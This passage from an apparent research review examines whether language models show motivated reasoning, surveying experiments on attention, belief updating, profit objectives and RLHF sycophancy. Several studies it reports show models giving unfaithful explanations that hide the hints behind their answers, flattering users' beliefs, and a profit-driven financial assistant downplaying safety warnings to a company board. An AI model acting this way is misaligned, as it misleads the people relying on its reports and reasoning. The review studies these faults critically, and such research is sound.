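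Changing many heads at once can also work less well than changing a few. With a false paragraph in the prompt, Gemma gave the answer it learned in training a probability of 0.03. Removing the most useful head raised this to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Li and colleagues think that changes in early layers alter what later heads do. They therefore run the model twice, saving the outputs of a few consistently helpful heads on the first run and adding scaled copies of them on the second. This could almost completely reverse the preference for the false paragraph.

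Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capital-city experiment on 31 models. They applied the models' final prediction step to each layer's output to see which answer was ahead at that stage. The trained answer and the false one separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. Rephrasing the question alone shifted the rate of trained answers by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting an irrelevant passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate of false answers from 29% to 93%, while similar filler had the opposite effect in some other models. A head's role in one prompt is therefore weak evidence about its role in another.

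New evidence can also suppress a trained belief before the two compete. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models that read both text and images a false statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, then asked about that subject by name or by picture. Asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the trained answer 2% of the time when the building was named and 83% when it was pictured.

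The feed-forward networks in the early and middle layers normally retrieve facts about a name. Paraselli and colleagues found that this retrieval weakens when the name's tokens attend to a conflicting statement. Blocking that attention made the trained answer more likely. Also resetting the feed-forward networks to their usual outputs removed most of the increase, which suggests that the attention had worked by changing the retrieval. Models take longer to recognise a picture, so the stored fact is already in place by the time the false statement could interfere. The difference between names and pictures was not universal, and it nearly vanished in the larger Gemma-3-27B.

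For named things, then, text that contradicts a belief learned in training can switch off part of that belief, which is roughly the opposite of the belief filtering out the text. But none of these experiments gave the model equally strong evidence on both sides. They show how a model chooses between a statement and its memory. A model could choose in any of the ways described and still weigh two competing documents fairly.

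### One wrong example among many

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) comes closer to testing surprising evidence. The researchers gave four small models worked examples from which to infer a rule, such as which arithmetic operation a symbol stood for, then made one example follow a different rule. Without the examples, the models could only guess, so trained knowledge of the answer played no part.

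That one example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when there were eight examples, seven of them correct. When the odd example changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, the wrong answer followed that example's rule 81% of the time. A sensible reader would hardly have been swayed, because even if each example had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and every wrong one followed the same rival rule, seven examples against one would favour the majority rule by more than 500,000 to 1.

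The odd example's large influence and the excessive weight that models gave to opposing advice both look like signs that surprising evidence attracts more attention. But the odd example's position could also explain its influence. The damage depended on where the example was, and Jiao and colleagues identified attention heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, that attend heavily to particular positions. If a head gives the third example most of its attention whatever it contains, an error there will do a lot of harm without attracting any extra attention. To separate the two explanations, one would have to check whether the third example gets more attention when it is wrong than when it is right.

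Jiao and colleagues found that the attention a head gave to an example correlated only weakly with how much the head's output changed when that example was wrong. They multiplied the two measures to choose which heads to remove. They also identified heads, mostly in late layers, whose support for the correct rule fell most when the wrong example was present. The internal evidence suggested that models represent both the correct and incorrect rules in their middle layers and settle on an answer only near the final layer.

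Removing either kind of head improved accuracy, but usually only slightly. The largest relative improvement was 11%, which would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 56%. In Qwen3-4B, removing five to ten heads never improved accuracy by more than 2%. Removing random heads made all four models slightly worse, so the selected heads contribute to the error, but most of it must come from elsewhere.

### Memory for expected and unexpected material

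GPT-4.1 was slightly worse at recognising facts it had seen when they contained nonsense strings, though a model might remember surprising text better if such text gets more attention. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave the model lists of facts about which person was in which place, then asked whether it had seen particular pairs. Its accuracy was 99.4% with ordinary words and fell to as low as 96.8% when nonsense strings replaced people, places or both. The model missed a few more real pairs and accepted a few more false ones.

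Nonsense strings must be far less predictable than ordinary words, so this result does not support the idea that surprise improves recall. It is only weak evidence that surprise harms recall, because nonsense strings also have no meaning and usually take up more tokens. Accuracy was also so close to 100% that surprise had almost no room to improve it.

The errors are more informative about familiarity. In a harder version, the experimenters varied how many facts each object and place appeared in, from 1 to 20. The model recognised real pairs at least 97% of the time at both extremes, but the share of false pairs it accepted (new combinations of objects and places it had already seen) rose from 17% to 53%. In another test, the model had to recognise words from lists built around a theme, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired". It wrongly recognised 11% of the missing theme words, such as "sleep",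 compared with 5% of other new words. The two smaller open models did not make this mistake with theme words.

So a model can treat a claim as something it has read because the claim fits the surrounding text. In a test of bias, the model could then attribute evidence for its belief to a document that doesn't contain that evidence. But even a model that recalled every finding on both sides perfectly could still give one side less weight.

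### An experiment that would connect surprise, attention and belief

None of these studies measured surprisal, attention and belief change on the same evidence. Linguists often combine surprisal and attention. *When Context Misleads* (2026) uses surprisal and attention entropy, a measure of how widely attention is spread, to study sentences that seem coherent but aren't. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) also measures both, but takes surprisal from one kind of model and attention from another. Imran and colleagues found smaller belief updates after less probable sentences, but sentence length could explain their result.

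The invented water filter from earlier, with its priors of 75% and 25%, would avoid that problem if the new reports differed only in their last word, "passed" or "failed". The experimenter would record four things:

- how probable the model thought "passed" was, relative to "failed", just before reading the word;
- how much attention each head gave to that word when the model answered, compared with an uninformative word in the same place;
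- how far the model's log-odds moved, compared with its answer after an uninformative report;
- how much of that movement remained when the experimenter replaced the attention weights with those from the opposite condition.

The weight b is the movement divided by the logarithm of the report's likelihood ratio (log 2, or 0.69). A model that moved by 0.90 after unexpected results and 0.60 after expected ones would have b values of 1.3 and 0.87. If swapping the attention weights between the two conditions removed this difference, attention would be the cause. Otherwise, the cause would lie elsewhere, perhaps in the values that the heads carry or in the feed-forward networks.

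| Pattern | Attention to an unexpected result | Weight on an unexpected result |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation-driven salience | lower | lower |
| Surprise-driven attention | higher | higher |
| Noticed but discounted | higher | lower |
| Copy suppression | higher in some heads | lower, for expected results too |

The third row is like the person who looks twice at the friend in the street and still doesn't believe it's them. Measuring only attention would not distinguish this case from the second row, and measuring only answers would not distinguish it from the first.

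Unusual wording can also make a result surprising, so experiments need to control for it. When a test is right two times in three and a well-calibrated reader is 75% confident in a claim, the expected result has a surprisal of 0.78 bits and the unexpected one 1.26, a difference of about half a bit. Replacing "passed" with an unusual synonym could easily add several bits. The experimenter should therefore write each result in both plain and unusual words. If unusual words changed the weight as much as unexpected results did, the model would be reacting to odd text rather than to a challenge to its belief.

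## Whether models avoid or explain away unwelcome evidence

Even a complete record of what a model attends to would not show whether it avoids evidence because the evidence is unwelcome, since a sentence can be surprising or noticeable without being unwelcome. To test for motivated avoidance, an experimenter has to give the model something that could function as a wish, or find something in its training that already does.

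### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Much of the research on motivated reasoning starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990). Someone with an accuracy goal wants to reach the right conclusion, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants to reach a particular one. Kunda argues that an accuracy goal leads people to use the memories, rules and strategies they consider most appropriate, while a directional goal leads them to use those most likely to give the answer they want. For example, people who want to believe that they will succeed academically may remember more of their past successes than their failures.

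In Kunda's account, people can't believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. They also keep an "illusion of objectivity", because they don't notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind. If this is right, motives should matter more when the evidence is ambiguous than when it is clear.

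Critics in the 1970s objected that prior beliefs could explain all the supposed evidence for motivated reasoning. People might draw flattering conclusions simply because those conclusions seemed more plausible to them. Kunda thought the dispute had lasted partly because researchers had not studied how motives affect reasoning. She reviews experiments on accuracy goals that show one way to study this. People who expected to have to justify their judgements showed less of a primacy effect if they learned this before they saw the information, but not if they learned it afterwards, just before they answered. So the goal seems to have changed how they took in the information.

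The same comparison would work on a language model. Because of the causal mask, a goal that comes after a document can't affect how the model processes the document's tokens, only how it uses them later. If a goal biased the answer only when it came before the document, the goal would probably be affecting how the model processes the document.

A model's directional goal could come from an identity assigned by the prompt, a preference produced by training, or a reward or objective in the task. It could also come from trying to please the user, but that needs separate tests. A model could have such a goal without having feelings. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a functional view of motivation, based on what models report and how they behave, and leaves aside whether they experience anything.

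### Political cues without an assigned identity

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four political experiments on ten models without assigning the models an identity. The original studies had 8,558 participants in total. In one, people read about a 2007 energy law. Some expected to justify their party affiliation, which was meant to give them a directional goal, and others expected to justify their opinion, which was meant to give them an accuracy goal. The other studies varied whether science had become politicised, how far apart the parties stood, and whether an issue affected the participant personally.

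The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare the average answers of models and people across the conditions of each study. Tau is 1 if both sets of averages rank the conditions in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The table shows the three models that answered often enough in all four studies.

| Model | Energy law | Fracking and nanotubes | Oil drilling and immigration | Tax cuts and student bill |
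|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

No model's answers correlated strongly with people's in any study. The highest correlation, 0.53, means that GPT-4o mini and the human participants agreed only about 76% of the time, ignoring ties, on which of two conditions should get the higher score. Asking some of the models to explain their answers changed the answers but did not make them match the human pattern.

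This is reasonable evidence that the cues don't affect models as they affect people, but weaker evidence that models lack directional goals. Expecting to justify a party affiliation can pressure someone to agree with their party only if they have one, so this cue may have no effect on a model that hasn't been assigned a party. A model could also respond to the cues consistently but differently from people, and a low correlation with human responses would not reveal that.

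In two of the studies, participants also rated the arguments for and against each policy. People's average opinions closely followed their ratings, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. The models' opinions followed their own ratings less closely, and o3-mini was the most consistent across both studies, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.66. The correlation should be high both for motivated readers, who rate arguments to suit the opinion they prefer, and for accurate readers, who base their opinion on the arguments. The models seem to have done less of both than people did.

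### When a model declines to answer

Many answers were missing. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave too few to analyse in any of the four studies, and four of the five reasoning models gave too few in at least two. In the energy study, the share of missing answers depended on the motivational cue for three models. In the study of oil drilling and immigration, the share for six models depended on whether they were in the control condition.

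Pate and colleagues suspect that some internal mechanism stops the models from answering. Developers often train models not to share opinions on divisive political questions. A model following such a policy would decline whichever side the evidence favoured, so its refusal would not show that it was avoiding unwelcome evidence, even though it might look like a person changing the subject. In the study of contested issues described earlier, Claude Opus 4 often refused to take a position until it had read some arguments, which is more like caution than avoidance.

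Some of the missing answers may instead come from reasoning models that hit the token limit while still reasoning. The researchers limited these models to 2,000 tokens, after finding in preliminary tests that they often failed to answer within 1,000.

An experimenter could distinguish avoidance from policy by keeping the topic and question the same and reversing only the conclusion of the evidence. A model that declined more often when the evidence went against one side would be avoiding unwelcome evidence. None of the manipulations in these four studies isolates the effect of the conclusion.

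### Reading a table with a stake in the answer

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues tested the effect of identity using a task with a correct answer. They gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an invented experiment, which in one version tested a skin cream. The table below has the same structure but different numbers.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
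|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 200 | 80 | 71% |
| Did not use it | 100 | 20 | 83% |

Participants saw only the counts, and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than those who didn't. Patients without the cream were more likely to get better. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that anyone who only compared 200 with 80, or 200 with 100, would wrongly conclude that the cream works. Across all versions, 59% of participants got the answer wrong.

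In another version, the same numbers described whether crime had gone up or down in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings, so the correct answer favoured the ban for some participants and counted against it for others.

When the table was about the skin cream, people who were good with numbers did much better than the others, and 75% of those in the top tenth answered correctly. When it was about the gun ban, only 57% of that top tenth did. Skill with numbers helped liberal Democrats mainly when the table showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans mainly when it showed the opposite. The two political groups differed most among the people who were best with numbers.

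Kahan and colleagues attribute this to differences in effort. People stop when the shortcut gives a welcome answer but look harder when it gives an unwelcome one, and those who are good with numbers then find the mistake. On this account, people only have to check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, without misreading or ignoring any numbers. Dorst's readers similarly look harder for flaws in studies they disagree with.

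Researchers have had more trouble reproducing the finding that the most numerate people are more polarised than reproducing the basic effect. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) gave a similar task about immigration to 746 people in Western Europe. They found that people read the numbers in line with their politics, but did not find that the most numerate were more polarised.

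The task has an advantage over asking people to rate a study, because the right answer depends only on what the table shows, not on a participant's opinion of gun bans or distrust of the researchers. But like the 1979 experiment, it can't separate expectation from motive, since someone who believes gun bans reduce crime has a good reason to double-check a table that seems to show the opposite.

### Motivation or imitation

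Identity seems to affect models more when the prompt assigns them one. Pate and colleagues contrast their results with two earlier studies in which models seemed to pursue different motivations. In 2025, Dash and colleagues gave models traits such as a political affiliation or a gender, and Eunjung Cho and colleagues gave them an occupation and a goal. Both teams found that this affected how the models did their tasks. But when Pate and colleagues added demographic details to their own study of fracking and nanotubes, the models still didn't reproduce the human pattern.

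It is hard to say whether a model with an assigned identity has a motive or is imitating someone who does. Its training text contains many arguments by committed partisans, so a model told to write as a conservative Republican can predict how such a person would respond to a table about gun control, including the mistakes they would make. The same doubt applies to the judges that Carro and colleagues assigned mistaken beliefs, since the prompt told them to answer from that perspective.

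One test would be to let the model read the table in its role, then remove the table so the model can't reread it, tell the model to drop the role, and ask what the table showed. If the model then answers correctly, it was probably acting, since a model that had taken in the evidence in a one-sided way should repeat its mistake.

Another test would examine the model's written reasoning. If the role affects how much the model checks, the model should stop at the raw counts when they favour its side and go on to calculate percentages when they don't. If the model is imitating a partisan, it may calculate the percentages in both cases and then report the answer its character would give. Both tests need a problem that the model sometimes gets wrong, but strong current models would probably calculate the percentages every time for a table this small.

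For someone relying on the answer, it may not matter much whether the bias comes from playing a role or from a preference learned in training. An assistant that misreads a table because it is playing a loyal party member is as misleading as one that misreads it because it prefers a certain result. The difference matters more for predicting when the problem will occur, since an imitated bias should disappear when the role does, but a preference from training would remain in ordinary use.

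### A goal that comes with the job

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) varied the model's goal. Eight models played a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each read a document containing a possible warning sign and a reassuring explanation from one of the company's experts. In one document, workplace injuries had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the total was still below the threshold for telling the board.

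Some prompts included a paragraph that made profit the primary objective and warned against both needless alarms and missed risks. This made the models 6.8 percentage points more likely to accept the reassuring explanation. The table shows some other effects.

| | No objective | Told to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended telling the board | 74.4% | 60.5% |
| Reasoning used money as a reason to escalate | 56.0% | 46.1% |
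| Reasoning used money to dismiss the risk | 24.2% | 36.1% |

The models acknowledged the risk in over 99% of their reasoning, with or without the profit objective. In Kunda's account, which So compares to this result, people look for a respectable argument for the conclusion they want. The effect appeared only with ambiguous documents. When a document described something like an immediate fire hazard, every model raised the alarm regardless of its objective.

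One objection is that the models were following instructions. A company that cares more about profit might reasonably set a higher threshold for acting, and so send fewer borderline cases to its board, without believing that its workers were any safer. This would also explain why the objective mattered only in borderline cases, since a small change in the threshold doesn't affect clear ones.

So offers two replies. First, the models also rated the risks as less severe, which a change in the threshold for acting should not cause. But So acknowledges that the form did not specify whether "severity" meant harm to people or to the business. Second, an objective about safety had almost no effect (0.6 points), although a model that simply followed instructions should have become more cautious. But every prompt already included a company policy of telling the board about worrying safety trends,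 so another instruction about safety may have added little.

In a follow-up on four models, telling the model to maximise profit raised acceptance of the reassuring explanation by 8.3 points. Telling it to use "sound business judgment" raised acceptance by 7.2 points, and an objective combining profit and safety raised it by 6.4. These similar increases make it harder to attribute the effect to a profit motive. Sound judgement doesn't favour either conclusion, so some of the effect may come from merely telling the model that its job is to make business decisions.

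The effect also varied widely between models, from more than 15 points for o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini to close to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. If profit objectives created something like a wish, they did not do so in every model.

In a cleaner version of this test, the model would estimate how likely a worker is to be injured in the next three months, because the right answer doesn't depend on what the company wants. The test would also include documents with good news about safety. A model whose objective had changed its beliefs should give a lower probability of injury after the same warning than a model without that objective. It should also change its estimate more after good news than after equally strong bad news. The water filter experiment described earlier would test for the same bias using evidence of known strength.

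### Looking for a preference from training

Training might also leave a model with a general preference for pleasant conclusions. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for one by asking 16 models how likely something was to succeed and, separately, how likely it was to fail. The scenarios did not state any probabilities. The researchers scored each pair of answers, in percentage points, as

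skew = probability of success − (100 − probability of failure)

The researchers treat a positive score as optimism. Fourteen of the models had positive average scores, up to 16.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged −7.7.

However, the formula is the same as adding the two probabilities and subtracting 100, so it treats success and failure alike. A model that gives success 70% and failure 45% scores 15, and so does one that gives success 45% and failure 70%, although only the first is optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama's introductory example, with success at 70% and failure at 15%, scores −15, which would count as pessimistic. The score measures whether a model gives too much probability to whatever outcome the question mentions.

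The benchmark doesn't show that models prefer good news, but its results still matter because they reflect something close to the tendency to say "yes" that can distort tests of confirmation bias. The score also seems to depend on training. When the researchers compared models before and after chatbot training, the score fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs.

Models' reluctance to praise harmful claims is more likely to be a trained preference, and it may explain why Gemma gave a low rating to a harmless sentence that resembled racist text.

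### Good news about a choice

An older experiment found a large difference between good and bad news. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, choose repeatedly between two slot machines. Each machine paid either 50 cents or nothing, and the prompt listed the results so far. The researchers then fitted a standard model of learning to Claude's choices:

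new value = old value + learning rate × (payout − old value)

The value is what the player expects a machine to pay. The best-fitting learning rate was 0.87 for payouts that were better than expected and 0.10 for payouts that were worse. Suppose Claude expected a machine to pay 25 cents. At these rates, a payout of 50 cents would raise that expectation to about 47 cents, but a payout of nothing would lower it only to 22.5 cents.

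In a second experiment, Claude also saw what the machine it hadn't chosen would have paid. For that machine, bad news counted for more than good news, the reverse of the pattern that looked like optimism. The table shows why this reversal matters.

| News | If Claude were optimistic | If Claude favoured its own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen machine pays more than expected | more weight | more weight |
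| Chosen machine pays less than expected | less weight | less weight |
| Other machine pays more than expected | more weight | less weight |
| Other machine pays less than expected | less weight | more weight |

Claude gave less weight to a good payout when it came from the machine it had not chosen. Such a payout suggested that Claude had chosen badly. Optimism does not explain this, because an optimist should welcome a good payout from either machine. A formula with one rate for news that supported the choice and another for news that went against it fitted better than a formula with four rates. Earlier experiments on people had found the same pattern.

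In a third experiment, Claude was sometimes told in the prompt that someone else had played. It seemed to learn equally from the other player's good and bad payouts, but more from good payouts than bad ones when the choices were its own (0.35 against 0.08). Schubert and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on the model being in control. Similarly, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma stopped defending an answer once it was attributed to another model in the prompt.

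Another possible explanation for the third experiment is that Claude favoured good news about the machine it thought was better and bad news about the other, whoever was playing. Claude mostly had reason to play the machine it thought was better, but the other player used both equally often, so the two biases could cancel out over the other player's turns. A single average learning rate would then hide them. Fitting separate rates for each machine would show whether this happened.

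The learning rates are also inferred from Claude's choices, since nobody asked it what it expected the machines to pay. A player who tended to repeat earlier choices out of habit would look much like one who ignored their bad results. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process might explain the pattern, and they tested only one model, which is now very old.

Even if the bias was real, it need not have come from a wish to have chosen well. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to earn as much as possible in such games, and these showed the same three patterns while outperforming both Claude and people. Favouring one's own choice can apparently be a good strategy in this kind of game, so training for reward could produce the bias.

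### Bad news about a patient

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* found that a model readily accepted that patients were getting worse, the opposite of what we would expect if models generally preferred good news. In an experiment on hospital records, Qwen3-8B estimated the risk that an intensive care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The researchers kept the model's earlier assessment the same and added respiratory measurements that were either worse or better than before.

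| Strength of the change | Rise in risk after worse results | Fall in risk after better results | Difference after correcting for room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 points | 11.7 points | −0.03 |
| Moderate | 30.9 points | 18.7 points | 0.06 |
| Strong | 45.2 points | 25.6 points | 0.16 |

Part of the difference arises because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall. To correct for this, the researchers divided each rise by the distance to 100% and each fall by the distance to zero. The last column subtracts the corrected fall from the corrected rise. Worse results still had more effect than better ones when the change was moderate or strong, but slightly less when it was subtle. Neutral information did not change the estimates, so the model was not raising them just because it read something new.

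This correction doesn't give the same answer as log-odds. Suppose an unbiased reader puts the risk at 30%. Bad news with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the estimate to 63%, covering 47% of the available room. Equally strong good news lowers it to 10%, covering 68% of the room. The corrected figures would therefore make this reader appear to favour good news. If the initial estimate were above 50%, they would make the reader appear to favour bad news.

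The result probably holds despite this problem, because the difference after strong evidence was positive at every level of earlier risk. It was largest, at 0.32, for the patients with the lowest earlier estimates. If those estimates were below 50%, an unbiased reader's corrected difference would have been negative.

It is unclear whether the good and bad results were equally strong evidence. The researchers matched the sizes of the changes in the measurements, but a drop in a patient's oxygen may better predict the next 24 hours than an equal rise does. If so, a good doctor would also react more to bad news. Alternatively, the model may have learned to be cautious about patients, because missing a dangerous decline is worse than a false alarm. That would justify calling for help sooner, but not estimating a higher probability of decline.

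The slot machine experiment with Claude and the hospital experiment with Qwen therefore do not support a general preference for good news. However, Claude had made a choice that a payout could show was right, while neither result in the hospital experiment was clearly welcome or unwelcome to Qwen.

### Reasoning towards an answer already chosen

Kunda's theory also covers how people justify a conclusion. A model that writes out its reasoning could similarly settle on an answer and then construct an argument for it. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for this inside three small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

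They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was a remark that an expert favoured one option, an earlier reply containing that option that the researchers had written for the model, or a tag in the prompt marking the option as correct. They then sorted the answers into three groups:

- motivated, if the model chose the hinted option only when it saw the hint;
- resistant, if it kept its original answer despite the hint;
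- aligned, if it chose the hinted option with or without the hint.

A motivated answer can read just like an aligned one, because the model may argue for the option without mentioning the hint. The researchers kept only cases where the model did not mention the hint, and trained probes on the models' internal activations to tell motivated answers from aligned ones.

Before the model had written any reasoning, a probe could predict fairly well whether the hint would change its answer. After the reasoning was complete, another probe could tell motivated answers from aligned ones. A probe could also identify which option the hint had favoured when tested at the start of the reasoning, but it did little better than chance in the middle and improved again towards the end. The models may have worked on the question for a while and then returned to the hint, although the probe's failure to find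 the information doesn't prove that it was gone.

These results suggest that the written argument often did not lead the model to its answer. But being able to predict an answer early does not show that the answer was already settled. Hints probably work best on questions where the model is uncertain, so the early probe might partly be detecting uncertainty. Comparing questions on which the model was equally uncertain without a hint could test this.

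"Motivated" is also too strong a word for what happened. An expert's opinion is evidence, and a model that changes its answer because of it may be reasoning well. The fault is that the model's explanation doesn't mention the expert. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not make the hinted option more desirable to the models, so their experiment tests whether models disclose their reasons more than whether they resist unwelcome conclusions.

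One detail does fit Kunda's idea that people need a plausible justification. The models followed hints least often on algebra problems and more often on common-sense questions. It is harder to write a convincing calculation that ends in the wrong number than a convincing argument for a wrong answer to a common-sense question, such as where someone would keep an umbrella. The models may also just have been more confident in their algebra answers.

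The most effective hint was the earlier reply, which the model had reason to treat as its own. This agrees with the ownership effects in the studies of advice and moral dilemmas. But the prompt then asked the model to explain its reasoning, which encourages it to defend what it has apparently just said. Training with rewards can also produce this kind of rationalising.

A model can also fail to use a conclusion without arguing against it. According to an informal observation on LessWrong, models sometimes reach a conclusion while reasoning and then don't use it. Similarly, some of the models that Sadhu and colleagues tested recognised that a new fact weakened their answer but kept the answer anyway. This might well be avoidance in a person, but in a model the conclusion may simply have had too little influence on the later text. Telling these explanations apart would require testing a model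 on welcome and unwelcome conclusions that are equally hard to reach, and counting whether it drops the unwelcome ones more often.

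## Evidence for and against what the user believes

A model may also weigh evidence to suit what the user believes. Suppose a user writes "I'm convinced the death penalty deters murder" and pastes in one study on each side. The model praises the study that finds deterrence and criticises the other. This looks like confirmation bias if the model already leaned towards deterrence, and like unusual openness to contrary evidence if it leaned the other way. In both cases the model may simply have followed the user, which is sycophancy.

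A model that agrees with a user might have given the same answer without seeing the user's opinion, so agreement alone doesn't show sycophancy. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) therefore compares answers to matched questions with and without the opinion, and counts only changes that the opinion caused. Even those changes may be partly justified, since the user's opinion is some evidence.

### How training on approval can produce it

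Developers often train chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people are likely to prefer, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that score well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reviews early evidence that this training encourages sycophancy. Perez and colleagues (2022) and others found that sycophancy tends to increase with model size and often increases after this training. Sharma and colleagues later found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for its truthfulness.

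A mild preference among raters can turn into a strong habit. In the standard method, the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other. Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score) and rescales, where β is how hard the training pushes for a high score. If all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers share another, this gives

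odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × (score for agreeing − score for correcting))

Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time before training, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. The agreeing answer then scores log 1.5 higher than the alternative. Training raises the rate of agreement to 27% with β at 1 and to 65% with β at 5. If the model almost never agreed before training, there is little agreement to amplify.

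Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took questions in which the user hinted at a wrong answer and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. So training on approval pushes towards agreement on a substantial minority of questions, but not on all of them.

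Raters may prefer an answer that matches the user's false belief because they share that belief, not because they are rewarding flattery. The model's sycophancy would then come partly from the raters' own confirmation bias. The researchers suspect the problem is worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

### How much of the shift the opinion justifies

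In *BASIL* (2025, presented at FAccT 2026), Atwell, Heydari and colleagues tried to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating. They asked six models for probabilities in three tasks: predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether behaviour was socially acceptable. Each question came with a piece of evidence. In the social acceptability task, this was a detail such as the country where the behaviour took place. In the other two, a GPT-5 model wrote evidence meant to make the outcome more likely.

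The models gave a prior and estimated the probability of the evidence if the outcome happened and if it didn't. Bayes' rule turns these numbers into the posterior that the model should report. The researchers then asked for the posterior in three ways: with no opinion stated, with a named stranger who, because of the evidence, "believes" the outcome will happen, and with "I believe" in place of the stranger. The version with the stranger controls for the possibility that an opinion is itself evidence.

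For example, suppose a model gives two negotiators a 50% chance of reaching a deal, and estimates that both sides would be willing to compromise in 60% of negotiations that succeed and 30% of those that fail. When told that both are willing, it should answer 67%, or odds of 2 to 1. Suppose it does, but answers 75% (3 to 1) if a stranger called Emma also expects a deal, and 80% (4 to 1) if the user does instead. Emma's opinion raises the log-odds by log(3/2), or 0.41. The user's raises them by a further log(4/3), or 0.29, which is the part that depends on the opinion being the user's.

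The table shows the average shifts. The last column shows where the user's extra influence would take an answer of 50%.

| Model | Shift from a stranger's opinion | Extra shift if it is the user's | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
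| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

The extra shift was statistically significant in every model, but it was small in the two commercial ones. It also depends on how it is measured. When the researchers sampled five answers to each question instead of taking the most likely one, the figure for the smallest Llama fell from 1.16 to 0.35.

Atwell and colleagues also measured how far each posterior was from the one Bayes' rule gave. The typical error was already between 0.20 and 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the user gave an opinion. The opinion changed the error by at most 0.06, and reduced it in two models, so most of these models' incoherence did not come from the user's opinion.

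They report that sycophancy increased the error when a model had already changed its answer too much in response to evidence, and usually reduced the error when the model had changed its answer too little. This is almost bound to happen, because if an answer is already too high and the user's opinion pushes it higher, the error must grow. Sycophancy can therefore hide another fault, since a model that reacts too little to evidence may get close to the right answer only because the user's opinion pushed it in that direction.

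A larger problem is that their Bayesian posterior accounts for the evidence but not the user's opinion. In the negotiation example, any answer above 67% counts as an error, even after the model has read Emma's opinion. The researchers could have asked the model how often users expect a deal when one happens and when one doesn't. If its estimates were 60% and 40%, the opinion's likelihood ratio of 1.5 would justify an answer of 75%, and only the last five points of the model's answer would be excessive.

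In two of the three tasks, the evidence was also written to support whatever the user predicted. BASIL therefore shows that a user's opinion shifts the model's answer, but not that the model gives less weight to evidence against that opinion. In the log-odds formula, the opinion could add a constant without changing b, the weight on the evidence.

### Users, friends and textbooks

Newer models also defer to sources other than the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) on multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly. They added a sentence to each question backing a plausible wrong option and changed only who backed it.

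Every source led the models to change some answers, but a professor or textbook did so much more often than the user, and the user more often than a friend of the user. When the user and a professor backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually followed the professor. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as having been right more often.

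The gap between the user and the friend resembles BASIL's extra shift, and could be a small amount of true deference to the user. It could also come from the wording, since someone who writes "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was C" may be hinting that they aren't convinced.

If models agree with users to please them, they should agree less when the user can't see the reply. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would read the reply or that only a private grader would, and said in both cases that the score depended only on accuracy. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. They checked that the models understood who would read the reply, partly with a small game in which the best move depended on who the reader was.

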